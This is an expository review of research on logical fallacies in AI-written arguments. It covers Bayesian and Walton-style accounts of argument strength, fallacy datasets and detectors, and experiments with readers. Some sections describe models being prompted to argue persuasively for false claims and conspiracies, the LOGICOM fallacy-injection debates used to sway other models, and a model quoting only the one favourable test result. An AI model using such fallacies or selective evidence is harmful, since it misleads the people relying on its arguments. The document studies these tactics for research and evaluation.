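People with a higher opinion of readers can accept much of this evidence and still deny that it shows irrationality. Nobody has time to check every argument, and a cue is worth using if it accompanies quality often enough. For example, imag­ine 200 arguments about speed cameras, 100 sound and 100 unsound. If 80 of the sound ones and 40 of the unsound ones are clearly written, two-thirds of the clearly written arguments are sound (80 out of 120), so a reader who knows nothing about crashes does better by trusting clear writing than by guessing.

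Similar reasoning supports the other cues. Experts are right about their subjects more often than strangers are, and several independent reasons are better than one. Even prior opinion can be a fair guide. A resident who has seen ten years of good data on speed cameras should suspect a mistake in a short argument that they do nothing, even before finding it. Marin and colleagues say that reasoning in line with an existing view is sometimes justified. But a strong prior opinion is a reason to doubt a conclusion, and their participants were supposed to rate only the justification, just as a reader who favours legalizing cannabis should still rate a bad argument for it as bad.

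The defence also works only if cues such as clarity still go with quality. If a model writes all 200 arguments clearly, only half of the clear arguments are sound, and the reader can't use clarity to tell which ones. A reader who still trusts clarity is applying a rule that worked well for human writing. The mistake may be understandable, but it leaves the reader open to fallacies.

### What would count in the view's favour

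If readers judge arguments mainly by cues other than logic, they should find a fallacious AI-written argument about as convincing as a sound one with the same tone, length and conclusion, and the two should change their beliefs by similar amounts. Changes that don't affect the logic, such as a new source label or more emotional wording, should influence ratings and beliefs at least as much as adding a fallacy does.

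If this view is right, readers who are looking for fallacies should miss them in arguments that support their own opinions and see them in sound arguments that oppose those opinions. They should also catch insults more easily than slippery slopes. Readers with more at stake personally should be more careful, but the first view implies this too, so that result would not show which view is right.

Models should also be able to argue for false answers about as persuasively as for true ones, because they can supply the same cues for either. Some early evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which found that the true side had no consistent advantage in persuasion when models argued for and against conspiracy theories.

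## The view that many so-called fallacies are reasonable arguments

The first two views differ on how often fallacies persuade readers, but both assume that a reader persuaded by a fallacy has made a mistake. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) challenge that assumption in *The rationality of informal argumentation*. They treat the textbook fallacies as patterns of argument that can be strong or weak, depending on their content.

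The argument from ignorance infers that something is true, or false, because nobody has shown otherwise. A standard textbook example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares this with the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Both arguments rest on a lack of evidence, and neither is valid. But the second can be a good reason to believe the drug is safe if enough people have looked for side effects in the right way. A reader who had learned to reject every argument from ignorance would also dismiss well-run safety trials that found no side effects.

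### Bayes' rule and the strength of an argument

Hahn and Oaksford express how strongly someone believes a claim as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). They measure an argument's strength by how much it should change that probability. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for the change, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

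posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds before the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and even impressive-sounding evidence should leave the reader's odds unchanged.

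"The drug is safe because the test found no harm" can be a fair argument or a nearly worthless one, depending on how often the test misses toxicity. Suppose a reader thinks a new drug is as likely to be safe as toxic, so the prior odds are 1. If the test gives a clean result for 95 percent of safe drugs and 30 percent of toxic ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. A clean result should then raise the odds that the drug is safe to about 3.2, which is a probability of 0.76, so the argument is fair. If the test instead gives a clean result for 90 percent of toxic drugs, the ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.90. The probability should then rise to only about 0.51, and the same argument is nearly worthless.

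More testing can make up for a poor test if the results are independent. Fifty clean results from the test that misses 90 percent of toxic drugs would then raise the probability of safety to about 0.94. But if the test missed the harm because it never examined the liver, repeating it would add nothing.

Finding harm is usually stronger evidence than failing to find it. The better test catches 70 percent of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, so a finding of harm raises the probability that a drug is toxic from 0.5 to 0.93. Hahn and colleagues show that, when a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe beforehand, an informative test has this asymmetry whenever it is better at identifying safe drugs than toxic ones. They explain that the ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts, and most people think ghosts unlikely to begin with.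 Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, call such textbook examples "not unsound but simply weak".

A reader's conclusion also depends on her starting belief. If she gives the drug only a 0.1 chance of being safe, a clean result from the better test should move her to 0.26. She still thinks the drug is probably toxic, but she has multiplied her odds by the same 3.2 as everyone else. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) point out in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that people with different priors can therefore reach different conclusions and still agree on which arguments are stronger.

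Under Bayes' rule, even a formal fallacy can have some merit. "If the cameras work, crashes will fall; crashes fell; so the cameras work" is invalid, but a fall in crashes can still be evidence that the cameras work. Suppose that after a month as bad as March, a quieter month would follow 75 percent of the time if the cameras on Harbour Road did nothing, and 92 percent of the time if they worked. A reader of the April argument who started out 50 percent confident that the cameras work should then end at about 55 percent, since 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.75) is 0.55. The commuter who found no fault with the argument ended at 55 percent. The retired statistician and the fined driver both ended at 70 percent, so they moved too far.

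### Experiments on arguments from ignorance

In the 2004 experiment, which used short dialogues on two topics, people found an argument more convincing when it was based on fifty tests instead of one, when the evidence was positive instead of negative, and when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion. Bayes' rule predicts all three effects. But the contrast between one test and fifty is easy to notice, so Hahn and colleagues ran a subtler experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University.

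In one of their dialogues, Brenda tells Adam that privatizing public transport is beneficial. Her source is either a newspaper interview with members of a research body or a television street interview with passers-by. Adam is either "fairly convinced" already or only "sort of" believes it. In a negative version, Brenda argues that privatizing is not beneficial. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should be after hearing her argument. The average rating was 5.58 with the reliable source and 3.21 with the unreliable one. It was 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones, and 4.47 when Adam's prior belief was stronger and 4.32 when it was weaker.

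All three differences were in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but only the source had much effect. A reader who ignored the reasoning and looked for a trustworthy source would also prefer researchers to passers-by, so the source's effect fits the second view equally well.

A second experiment concerns the ghost argument, which infers that something exists from a lack of evidence that it doesn't. Hahn and colleagues ask the reader to imagine checking with the organizer of a staff picnic whether a colleague named Smith is coming. The organizer replies that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is no evidence that he's coming if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everyone has answered, he is coming. The strength of the argument depends on how complete the organizer's information is.

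They tested this idea on 72 undergraduates with arguments about library books, hospital notes, train timetables and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Across the four topics, arguments with the ghost pattern averaged 3.36 out of 10, so participants did not dismiss them. In the library example, the pattern was rated higher than an ordinary argument from ignorance. Participants gave 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it isn't, and 4.0 to the inference that it isn't there because the catalogue doesn't say it is. Both arguments relied on the same source and used nearly the same wording, so tone or authority can't easily explain the difference. Participants seem to have drawn on what they knew about library catalogues.

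### Experiments on slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument opposes a first step because it could lead to a bad outcome, so the argument's strength depends on how bad that outcome would be and how likely it is. Hahn and Oaksford compare the warning that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use with the warning that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if the two outcomes were equally likely, only the increase in heroin use would be much of a reason against legalization. Bayesian decision theory multiplies each possible outcome's value by its probability, so even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify avoiding the first step.

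Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, showed sixty psychology students arguments that varied in how likely and how bad the feared outcome was. One argument opposed legalizing voluntary euthanasia. In its strongest version, doctors warned that clear guidelines would be difficult to write, and the feared outcome was "medical murder". In its weakest version, doctors reported that most hospital patients were unconcerned, and the feared outcome was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. Other arguments dealt with identity cards, newspaper deliveries and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs.

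Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more probable, and also when it was worse. Decision theory also predicts that the two factors strengthen each other, since a terrible outcome matters more when it is likely. That effect was not statistically significant. Corner and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and report finding the effect in later work.

These ratings show that people distinguish between slippery slope arguments, but not that taking a first step really makes the later ones more likely. Corner and colleagues looked for a mechanism in how people categorize things. They told another sixty students about a fictional dispute over which parts of Finland deserved protection for having an unusually high number of large animal species. Some students had to decide whether a place with 179 species qualified. Of the 15 who knew that a place with 194 species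 had qualified, 11 said yes, compared with none of the 15 who knew that the nearest qualifying place had 218.

The remaining students instead read a slippery slope argument that protecting the place with 194 species, or in another version the one with 218, would lead to protecting the place with 179. They gave the 194-species version an average rating of 4 and the 218-species version 2.6. They found the argument more convincing in the same case where a precedent had changed other students' decisions.

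So a slippery slope can be real when accepting each case makes the next one look ordinary. The argument "Take these cameras down and soon nobody will obey any traffic law" depends on a long series of such changes, and the Finnish example is evidence for only one. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, describe later research in which characteristics of the speaker also affected how people rated slippery slopes.

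### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton reached a similar conclusion without using probabilities. In *On a razor's edge*, he argues that many appeals to expert opinion are reasonable but defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. Someone making such an appeal reasons that a claim is plausible because an expert in the relevant field has asserted it. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Walton's six critical questions for these arguments. The table applies them to the argument that the cameras work because the ministry's crash statisticians say so.

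| Critical question | What a resident might ask |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How much do these people know about crash statistics? |
| Field | Does their expertise cover the effects of speed cameras? |
| Opinion | Did they say that the cameras work on Harbour Road, or only on most roads? |
| Trustworthiness | Are they honest, and do they gain anything if the cameras stay? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree with them? |
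| Backup evidence | What data are they relying on? |

Someone who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion provisionally. According to *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), asking a critical question suspends the argument until its proponent gives a good answer, even if the question doesn't show that the conclusion is false. In an example Walton borrows from the philosopher John Pollock, an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object removes the reason for that conclusion, although the object may still be red.

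Walton is less confident than Hahn and Oaksford about how people respond in practice. He warns that experts have a halo effect, so people give their opinions too much credit and feel presumptuous questioning them. One of the most common faults he finds in everyday appeals to expertise is that the arguer doesn't name the expert, so readers can't find out about them.

Walton's questions fit well with Bayes' rule. A racing driver who knows nothing about crash data might praise the cameras whether or not they worked, so the driver's praise has a likelihood ratio near 1. Praise from statisticians who would give it only if the data supported it has a much higher ratio. In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built Walton's pattern into a Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain things affect one another's probabilities. People's judgments in two experiments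 were broadly consistent with the network.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks that even ordinary appeals to expertise are weak, citing research in which experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. In Bayesian terms, Mizrahi is claiming that an expert's word usually has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Walton answers that the argument includes more than the expert's assertion, since the critical questions add further premises. The weight a particular expert's word deserves then depends on that expert's record and evidence, and a reader often doesn't know either.

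### Objections to the Bayesian account

A common complaint is that Bayes' rule can make almost any reaction look rational. The driver who moved from 50 to 70 percent after reading the April argument could say he thought a quieter month was 2.3 times as likely if the cameras worked as if they didn't, and Bayes' rule would then put him at about 70 percent. Researchers can make people's answers look rational in the same way if they choose the probabilities after seeing the answers.

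*Rational argument, rational inference* accepts that a good fit of this kind shows only that the answers are compatible with the theory, and describes two stricter tests. In one, by Harris, Hsu and Madsen, participants read five arguments that each opposed something, such as a transport policy or a film, because Hitler had favoured it. They rated how convinced the listener should be, then estimated what proportion of good policies, and of bad ones, Hitler had been responsible for. Bayes' theorem, applied to these estimates without any adjustment by the researchers, predicted 92 percent of the variation in average ratings between topics.

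That result is less decisive than the percentage suggests. There were only five topics, and participants gave their ratings before their estimates, so some may have chosen estimates that justified their ratings. The other test avoids this problem. Harris and Hahn showed participants maps on which imperfect witnesses had marked where a body might be, and the proportions of shaded squares fixed the relevant probabilities. Bayes' theorem predicted 91 percent of the variation in participants' judgments. But participants were combining testimony and could see the probabilities on the map, whereas an argument about speed cameras doesn't give readers the probabilities.

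Walton also objects that people can rarely put exact numbers on their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough numbers will do, just as a carpenter may not care whether a board is 5.5 or 5.7 centimetres wide. A five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" may be precise enough. This is a fair answer for comparing strong arguments with weak ones, but rough numbers make it hard for a researcher to judge whether one reader's belief changed too much.

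Circular arguments are harder to fit into the Bayesian account. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, and a reader who treated the premise as a newly learned fact would have to become certain of the conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford say instead that such an argument does not change belief at all, and is therefore as weak as an argument can be. They are surely right that it is weak, but their verdict assumes that a restatement gives the reader no new evidence, and that assumption does not follow from Bayes' rule.

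Most real circular arguments have an intermediate step. Hahn and Oaksford give the example of someone who believes in God on the authority of the Bible and trusts the Bible because God is its author. They compare this with a physicist's argument that electrons exist because we can see three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber, and those tracks are signatures of electrons. Each argument has a premise that presupposes its conclusion, but Hahn and Oaksford think the physics argument is stronger because the tracks are hard to explain without electrons, while the Bible's contents have many other plausible explanations.

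Walton would look at the purpose of the discussion instead. Corner (2008) objects in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* that the two arguments could occur in identical conversations and still differ in strength. But a critic can say the Bayesians have replaced the physicist's circular argument with a better one, because "These tracks would be very unlikely without electrons" gives a reason that doesn't assume electrons exist.

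A last objection is that an argument can shift a probability in the right direction and still be an unfair move in a discussion. Van Eemeren and colleagues define fallacies by their effect on the discussion, and many ad hominem attacks are unfair in this way. For example, an engineer's two speeding fines might be slight evidence that she is biased against cameras, but telling the town to ignore her figures because of the fines would still prevent a proper examination of the figures.

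Corner and Hahn (2013) separate theories about whether claims are true from theories about how people should conduct an argument. Hahn and Oaksford accept that both kinds of standard are necessary. Silencing an opponent is wrong partly because the best argument may then go unheard. But Hahn and colleagues deny that rules of discussion can explain why the ghost argument is weak. Some philosophers say it is flawed because it shifts the burden of proof onto the listener. Hahn and colleagues reply that it does this only if the lack of disproof is a bad reason to believe the claim, so the listener must first judge how strong that reason is.

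### How far a reader should have moved

Researchers who count every persuaded reader as fooled will wrongly include the commuter, who moved five points on evidence that justified a move of about five. They need some idea of how far the argument should have moved her. They can ask readers for their own estimates of the likelihoods, as Harris, Hsu and Madsen did, or compare the effect of the fallacious argument with that of a closely matched sound one. Bare circular arguments are simpler to check, because restating a conclusion should not move anyone.

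The same caution applies to ratings. Marin and colleagues treated high ratings of fallacies as failures to recognize them, and their Finnish participants rated slippery slopes and appeals to ignorance highest. Hahn, Oaksford and Corner have shown most clearly for these two types that an argument's strength depends on its content. An average rating of about 2.6 out of 5 may be fair for some of those arguments. Annotators also have reason to disagree about whether such borderline cases are fallacies, which complicates any definition of manipulation that relies on their labels.

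The Bayesian account doesn't justify the Finns' preference for fallacies that support their own side, though, because the likelihood ratio doesn't include a reader's prior odds. Responding to a source label is easier to defend. Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* treats the reliability of the source as part of an argument's strength, so a reader who trusts a factual claim less after learning that a model wrote it may be reasoning well.

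An AI-written argument can also mislead by selecting evidence. Suppose ten laboratories run the better of the two drug tests, and someone asks a model to argue that the drug is safe. Even if the drug is toxic, there is a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>) that at least one laboratory will get a clean result, and the model can mention only that one. A reader who thinks it was the only test will be misled despite applying Bayes' rule correctly to the evidence in the text, and will raise the probability that the drug is safe from 0.5 to 0.76. A reader who knows that the model would have quoted a clean result if there was one, and knows nothing about the other nine results, should raise it only to about 0.51.

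## How AI arguments with and without fallacies are made and labelled

All three views predict how people will respond to sound and fallacious arguments, so researchers need both kinds to test them. They can ask a model to write a particular fallacy, have it reword an existing one, collect arguments it writes when the prompt doesn't mention fallacies, or have it change a sound argument just enough to make its reasoning fallacious. They must also confirm which arguments are fallacious, which is harder than producing them.

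### Prompts, rewrites and matched pairs

The most direct method is to name the fallacy in the prompt. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*. They gave ChatGPT a topic, a side to argue, a definition of one type of fallacy and some examples, and asked for an argument of that type in at most 25 words. In one of the resulting arguments, the speaker knows someone who smoked cannabis and became successful, and concludes that everyone who smokes it will succeed.

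Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used a longer process to build LoFa, a test of whether fallacies mislead models themselves. For each of 1,952 factual questions, a program fetched true facts from Wikipedia, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, invented false ones that sounded scientific. Ten copies of DeepSeek-R1, each assigned one type of fallacy, then used this material to argue for a wrong answer. Another copy named the fallacy in each argument, and if the name didn't match the assigned type, the process started again. This produced 19,492 arguments. The checking model agreed with a panel of five people more than 95 percent of the time, but it was told to pick the best fit from a list of ten fallacies that didn't include "no fallacy" as an option.

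People can also write the first draft. For *CoCoLoFa*, 143 crowd workers read news articles and drafted comments on them, usually with an assigned fallacy. They could ask GPT-4 for suggestions up to five times per comment, but they had to type the final text themselves, and they followed the suggestions completely in only 3 percent of comments. The 7,706 comments include 3,130 without an assigned fallacy, which researchers can use to measure false alarms. But the comments mix human and AI writing, so they are less useful for studying AI arguments.

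A model can also reword arguments that already contain fallacies, as in Chen and colleagues' emotional rewrites. This is a good way to test whether wording makes a fallacy harder to spot, provided the model doesn't change the reasoning. It can't show what effect the fallacy itself has, because every version contains one.

To isolate the effect of a fallacy, researchers need pairs of arguments that differ only in their logic. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) used GPT-4 to generate 703 pairs of sound and fallacious arguments, each pair meant to share its topic, structure, length, tone and most of its wording. In one pair, a man hasn't eaten in 12 hours. The sound version concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player. The premise is identical, so only the inference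 can be at fault. But the conclusions differ, so researchers couldn't use this pair to compare how much each version changes the same belief.

Other pairs match less closely. In the version of one pair without a fallacy, a plant dies because it had no sunlight for two weeks. In the fallacious version, the plant dies shortly after someone plays a rock song, and the speaker blames the music. The two versions differ in their facts as well as their reasoning.

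### The LOGICOM debates

An earlier test, LOGICOM, combined prompting with rewriting. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had models debate 200 claims from a New York Times debate series, such as that declawing cats should be illegal. GPT-3.5 tried to convince another model, either GPT-4 or a second GPT-3.5.

In one set-up, the persuader worked alone. In another, a helper model rewrote each of the persuader's replies to include a fallacy. In a third, the helper rewrote them to be persuasive but fair, so that the researchers could check whether any kind of help would have made the persuader more successful. Debates lasted up to ten rounds, and the researchers ran each set-up three times for every claim.

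The GPT-3.5 debater accepted 29 percent of claims when the persuader worked alone and 37 percent when the helper added fallacies. For GPT-4, the figures were 37 and 67 percent. The paper's headline result is that fallacies convinced the two models 41 and 69 percent more often, but these averages give increases of about 28 and 81 percent. The comparison with the fair helper is more informative. Only the fallacious helper convinced GPT-4 on 28 percent of claims, and only the fair helper did so on fewer than 1 percent.

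These debates took place in the summer of 2023 between models that are now old, and they provide no direct evidence about human readers. They also produced more than 5,000 pairs of logical and fallacious arguments. Another model, Google's PaLM, checked the labels.

Either argument in these pairs may be mislabelled. The persuader was told to think critically and be convincing, but it wasn't told to avoid fallacies, so some of its "logical" arguments may be fallacious too. The helper's list of fallacies included "false information", so some of the "fallacious" arguments may contain a factual error but no fallacy.

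### What models write unprompted

Mouchel and colleagues measured how often models produce fallacies without being asked to. They had several models write arguments on 100 topics, first with a plain request and then with a definition of fallacies, two examples and an instruction to avoid them. They used GPT-4 to label each argument as fallacious or not.

| Model | Fallacious after a plain request | Fallacious after a warning |
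|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 21% | 14% |
| Mistral, a small French model | 38% | 18% |
| Llama-2, a small model from Meta | 55% | 21% |
| Llama-2 with text from Wikipedia | 37% | 19% |

If GPT-4's labels are right, about one in five of GPT-3.5's arguments contained a fallacy when none was wanted. The "logical" arguments in LOGICOM also came from GPT-3.5, so they could contain fallacies at a similar rate. Llama-2's large improvement after the warning came mainly from a drop in circular arguments, from 29 percent to 5 percent.

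Unprompted arguments are the closest to what users read, but they don't come with a sound counterpart, so a researcher has to find or write one for an experiment.

### Training a model to avoid fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues then trained Llama-2 and Mistral to write fewer fallacies. They took 1,968 short arguments, which they assumed were sound, and had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts for each, giving 7,872 pairs. The pairs covered 13 types of fallacy, in the same proportions as in LOGIC, an older collection drawn largely from teaching materials.

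The models first learned to imitate the sound arguments. Preference training then made the sound argument in each pair more likely and the fallacious one less likely. This treats all fallacies alike, so the researchers added a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of an argument and estimates the probability of each fallacy type, and of no fallacy. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which now had two parts:

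loss = preference loss + 0.3 × classification loss

For each pair, the classification loss is −w<sub>0</sub> log p<sub>0</sub> − w<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>. Here p<sub>0</sub> is the probability the classifier gives to "no fallacy" for the sound argument, and p<sub>k</sub> is the probability it gives to the correct type for the fallacious one. The weight w<sub>k</sub> is that type's share of the training data, and w<sub>0</sub> equals the smallest of these shares.

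Hasty generalizations made up 18 percent of the data. If the classifier gives the correct label a 50 percent chance for one of them, the penalty is 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.12. At 90 percent, the penalty falls to about 0.02. Mistakes on rarer types get smaller penalties, so the model learns most about the common types.

GPT-4 found fallacies in 34.5 percent of Llama-2's arguments after training by imitation alone and in 17 percent after the full training, so the rate roughly halved. The paper reports this drop of 17.5 percentage points as a reduction of "up to 17.5%". Mistral's rate fell from 32.5 to 19.5 percent.

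Llama-2 improved because its hasty generalizations fell from 27.5 to 7 percent, though appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 1 to 2.5 percent. On 100 topics from a different debate collection, the training lowered its fallacy rate only from 58 to 45 percent.

Human judges compared arguments from the trained versions of Llama-2 with arguments from the version that had only learned by imitation. They preferred the version trained on preferences with the classifier 46 percent of the time and the imitation-only version 23 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. The version trained on preferences without the classifier won slightly more often (50.3 percent) but lost much more often (40.3 percent), so the classifier seems to have prevented bad arguments more than it produced better ones. However, judges were asked to choose the argument that addressed the topic and stance most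 clearly, so they may have rewarded clarity rather than logic.

The fallacy rates depend on GPT-4's labels, and the evidence for the accuracy of those labels is mixed. When three crowd workers sorted each of 200 arguments into the 13 types or "not a fallacy", at least two of them chose the same label in only 47 percent of cases. Mouchel and colleagues then showed workers GPT-4's answer and asked whether they agreed, and the majority did in 95.5 percent of cases. People can easily go along with a plausible answer they are shown, so the 47 percent is probably a better guide to how difficult the task is.

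### Arguments for false claims

Language models are less likely to argue soundly when they have to defend a falsehood. Shen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 to support 400 debatable claims, for example that assisted suicide should be legal. They also asked the models to defend wrong answers to 488 factual questions, for example that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust (it is oxygen). DeepSeek-V3's arguments were sound for 94 percent of the debatable claims and 25 percent of the wrong answers. GPT-4's figures were 92 and 9 percent.

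Only another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the arguments were sound. Part of the drop may come from how soundness is defined, since a sound argument in the strict sense can't have a false conclusion. An argument for a false claim can be sound only in the everyday sense, such as one based on a clean test result for a drug that is toxic. A model that recognises a conclusion as false may also give good reasoning a lower rating for that reason.

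The percentages also don't separate bad inferences from invented facts. They suggest that a model's argument for a false claim usually contains one or the other, so in experiments that compare arguments for true and false claims, the arguments will usually differ in quality too.

### Fallacies in conversations with people

The largest count of fallacies in human conversations with models comes from the Talk2AI project, which Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each talked with one of four models once a week for four weeks. Each person kept to one topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The 3,080 conversations each had ten messages from the person and ten replies, for a total of 61,600 messages. Software flagged fallacies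 in 17 percent of the people's messages and 14.5 percent of the models'. The models' fallacies were less varied than the people's and often involved irrelevant reasons or false causes.

After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their views. Carrillo and colleagues report that fallacy measures were among the significant predictors in their statistical models, but those models covered four outcomes, including how human the AI seemed and how much of a hypothetical €100 people would keep instead of donating. The main results don't show whether fallacies were associated with more or less opinion change. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of opinion change, and the researchers conclude that people's stable traits mattered more than passing features of a conversation.

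Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because nobody assigned the fallacies at random. For example, a model might use worse arguments with people who keep objecting. Fallacies would then be correlated with smaller changes of opinion even if they had no effect.

### Whether one message in six is believable

A model translated the Talk2AI messages from Italian into English, and a small classifier called DistilBERT gave each message a probability for each of 13 types of fallacy. No human annotator checked the labels. The researchers counted a message as fallacious if its probability was at least 0.2 for equivocation (using a word in two senses), 0.5 for any of three other types or 0.8 for any of the rest. They based these thresholds on the distribution of the classifier's scores, and different thresholds would have given a different rate of fallacious messages.

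The classifier was also trained on LOGIC, which, according to *CoCoLoFa*, contains no sound arguments. It was therefore trained to tell one fallacy from another, but not to tell fallacies from sound reasoning. It might label a sound argument about causes a false cause with high confidence, because that is the fallacy the argument most resembles.

Singh found that a detector trained on the CoCoLoFa comments flagged 96 of 150 sound arguments (64 percent) as fallacious, even though its training included sound arguments. One of the flagged arguments was that the speaker should go to the gym more often because studies show exercise improves cardiovascular health. After Singh added the matched pairs to the training data, the detector flagged 40 of the 150 (26.7 percent). It still flagged fair concerns about who had funded a study as ad hominem attacks, and it missed some appeals to pity and false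 causes.

These arguments, mostly from Reddit, were a deliberately hard test. About 60 percent of the sound ones included phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which are also common in fallacies. Ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Larger models are sensitive to how the prompt is worded. Llama-3.3-70B, a much bigger model from Meta, flagged 74 percent of the same sound arguments when Singh asked whether each had a logical fallacy. The model flagged 18.7 percent when the prompt briefly defined "valid" and "fallacy" and asked for one of the two labels.

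Even a modest rate of false alarms could explain much of the Talk2AI result. Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of fallacies and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound messages. If 56 of every 1,000 messages from the models are fallacious, it will flag about 50 of those and 94 of the others. That comes to 14.4 percent, almost exactly the reported rate, yet about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The reported rate is also compatible with a true rate of 29 percent, if the classifier raised no false alarms but missed half of all fallacies.

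### Why human labels also disagree

Checking the labels by hand would help, but even experts often disagree. Two people with doctorates in linguistics, each with at least 20 years' experience of working with texts, labelled 237 of the CoCoLoFa comments. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Two raters agreed on 84 of 100 arguments from Singh's pairs, where chance would produce agreement on about half, so kappa was (0.84 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.68.

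The two CoCoLoFa experts averaged only 0.47.

| Label | Agreement between the experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Appeal to worse problems ("others have it worse, so this doesn't matter") | 0.74 |
| Slippery slope | 0.68 |
| Appeal to majority | 0.63 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.46 |
| No fallacy | 0.28 |
| False dilemma | 0.27 |
| Hasty generalization | 0.21 |

The two experts mostly disagreed about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, not about which one. The argument in one comment on abortion law was that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy is about. One expert called this a fallacy, and the other thought it was a fair point about the meaning of democracy. Hahn and Oaksford would expect such borderline cases.

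An argument written to contain a particular fallacy may not contain it. The experts sometimes found a different fallacy from the assigned one, and they judged that 12 of the 237 comments only resembled fallacies. A model prompted for a slippery slope can likewise produce a reasonable warning. Researchers can keep only the arguments that several people label the same way, but the remaining fallacies will then be more obvious than the ones readers usually encounter.

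### Keeping everything but the logic the same

Even when the labels are correct, sound and fallacious arguments may differ in other ways that affect readers, and differences in length are easy to overlook. In Mouchel and colleagues' training data, the sound arguments had 5 to 20 words, while the fallacious ones could have up to 25. A reader who likes detail might prefer the longer argument whatever its logic. Researchers can prevent this by setting the same word limit for both versions and comparing word counts afterwards.

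Tone is harder to match because some fallacies are rude by nature. One ad hominem argument in LoFa calls geologists "tenured dinosaurs", and readers may reject it for the insult alone. A researcher can separate the two effects by writing four versions of an argument: calm and sound, calm and fallacious, heated and sound, and heated and fallacious. Comparing the calm versions shows the effect of the fallacy, and comparing the sound versions shows the effect of tone.

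False facts are the biggest problem in LoFa. One of its appeals to authority cites an invented geologist whose team found that silicon makes up 62 percent of the Earth's crust. If that were true, silicon would be the most abundant element, so a reader persuaded by the argument may have made no error in logic. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only true facts, or by setting the argument in an invented town and telling readers to take the figures as given.

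The versions with and without a fallacy should also offer the same kind of evidence for the same conclusion. One LoFa argument about the Earth's crust shifts to the danger of asteroids, and a reader could notice the change of subject without assessing any reasoning.

The argument about Harbour Road can meet all these conditions:

> Harbour Road had 120 crashes in the three years before the town installed cameras and 75 in the three years after. The number of crashes did not change on similar roads without cameras. The cameras have probably reduced crashes.

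A researcher can make this argument fallacious by changing "years" to "months" in both places and the numbers to 8 and 5. Crashes still fall by 37.5 percent, and the length, tone, subject and conclusion stay the same. But a drop of three crashes could easily be luck, while a drop of 45 is much harder to explain that way.

Several people who don't know which version is which should then confirm the labels. In the experiment, each reader should see only one version, because anyone who saw both would notice the changed words. The researcher also needs many pairs on different subjects, since the result for a single pair might depend on what people already think of speed cameras.

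## Whether readers notice fallacies when asked to look

The most direct test of detection is to show people sound and fallacious arguments and ask which are which. A useful score has to weigh hits (fallacious arguments called fallacious) against false alarms (sound arguments called fallacious).

Researchers usually apply signal detection theory, which in this case assumes that each argument gives a reader some impression of how flawed it is. Fallacious arguments seem more flawed on average, but some sound arguments seem worse than some fallacies. The reader calls an argument fallacious if the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the criterion. A suspicious reader has a low criterion, and so catches more fallacies but also raises more false alarms.

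The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression from fallacious arguments and the average impression from sound ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A reader who can't tell the two kinds of argument apart has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so d′ is 0.

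| | Suspicious reader | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 91% | 80% |
| False alarms | 70% | 30% |
| z(hits) | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| z(false alarms) | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| d′ | 0.8 | 1.4 |

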